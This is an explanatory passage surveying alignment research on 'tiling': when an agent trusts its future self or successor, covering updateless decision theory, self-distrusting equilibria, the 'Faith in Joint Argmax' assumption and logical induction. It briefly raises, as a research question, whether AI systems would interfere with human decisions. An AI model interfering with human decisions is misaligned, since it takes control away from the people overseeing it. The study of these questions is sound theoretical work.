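Other researchers have kept MIRI's original question of when an agent would leave its successor as it is. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join Abram Demski's project on tiling, describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification. It also raises the questions of when people can justifiably trust AI systems and whether AI systems would interfere with human decisions. One commenter on the call reports losing interest in the Löbian approach, saying that results based on probability can be strong enough and look less suspicious.

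In work published in March 2025, Demski and colleagues say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. They study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its utility depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that only pretends to and then behaves as the rewired robot would have. Without this fairness condition, the environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves.

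Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already chosen everything, much as it does in backward induction, so there is no later decision to trust.

The other version chooses each response separately, while uncertain about the others. This leaves room for the Vingean principle but can cause the agent to work against itself. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q) dollars, so green is better only if q is above one third. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red both times, and its expectation will be correct. It would rather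 modify itself to press green both times.

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* studies a similar failure by treating the successive moments of one agent as players in a game. It describes a pattern that is stable even though it is self-punishing. An agent and its later self can therefore fail to cooperate even when they have the same goal and design.

Demski and colleagues could rule this out by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions at least as good. They prove a tiling result this way but call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

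Their third theorem comes closer to what MIRI wanted. The agent knows that its other choices will follow the same decision rule, but it doesn't need to know what they will be. Each self-modification can change only one response, and it can't force further modifications. The theorem still needs some assumptions about coordination, and also one that Demski and colleagues call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The full assumption concerns pairs of choices, but for a single choice it is

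$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{I do what I calculate to be best}] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{I do } a].$$

Suppose the agent estimates that one action is worth 0.8 and another 0.5, but thinks its later self has a 10% chance of choosing the worse one. It expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 from leaving the choice to its later self, so it would do better to modify itself now to guarantee that it takes the action worth 0.8. The theorem prevents this by assuming that the agent values the unknown result of its later self's calculation at 0.8 or more.

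Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The 0.8 in the delegation example raises the same difficulty. In both cases, the agent can avoid predicting the successor's choice only if it already has a good estimate of that choice's value.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and hope that a version of logical induction could provide a more realistic account of this estimate. But an updateless agent relies on its prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They would like an agent to learn from the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate this with practice coin flips in a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails.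 The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

For an agent that learns by thinking, an observation would have to include its entire state of belief. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has no beliefs about its own entire state of belief. This is close to Kosoy's complaint that an agent is too big for its own hypothesis space, and it arises here in work that aimed to establish trust. Demski and colleagues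 describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat for extending an inductor's beliefs to such long sentences, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem for the resulting agent.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken their strongest assumption. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε, and derives that no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. It then argues that the average error over all rounds goes to zero if the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the rewards.

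The average error can go to zero even if large errors keep occurring. Suppose the agent makes an error of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and no error in other rounds. After a million rounds it has made 20 errors, so the average is only 0.00002. The decision to hand over the dam for good could fall in one of those rounds, and a low average doesn't rule that out.

The argument also holds only if the agent's choices in different situations are suitably independent. Suppose one action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, while another yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better either way. But if the agent believes it will choose badly elsewhere only if it takes the first action, it expects 0.2 from the first and 0.8 from the second, so it picks the second. The paper proposes to remove the need for independence by requiring the agent to explore. That is reasonable for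 recurring decisions, but an agent can't try several options when a decision is irreversible.

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports a more modest improvement in a later paper, *Communication & Trust*. The March 2025 results treated self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work as intended. In the later paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since an agent that is part of the world might accidentally damage itself while doing something else.

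According to Abram Demski's profile on the site of MATS, a research mentorship programme, he has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory and is using logical induction to study when one reasoner should trust a separate one. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

The market behind logical induction suggests part of an answer. If one inductor can see another's prices, a trader in the first inductor's market can buy any sentence that the second prices more highly. If this trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, the first inductor would have to change its prices until the opportunity disappeared. It would thus learn to defer to a better reasoner on questions whose answers it eventually sees. It would have no track record to rely on for a question that comes up only once, and it couldn't infer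 from good prices alone what the other reasoner intends to do.
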